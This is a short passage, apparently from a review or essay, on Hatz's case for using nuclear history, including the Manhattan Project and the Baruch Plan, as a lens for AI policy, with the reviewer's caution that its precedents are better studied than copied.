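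Hatz defends the comparison without claiming that the two technologies are much alike. Nuclear history provides terms for analyzing rivalry, examples of what failed, and proof that governments have seriously considered radical ideas. Learning why a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful. These are fair reasons to study the case but weaker reasons to copy policies from it, and radical precedents can encourage bad ideas as well as good ones. Both the commission that wanted a new Manhattan Project and the Coalition that wants a new Baruch Plan drew on this history.
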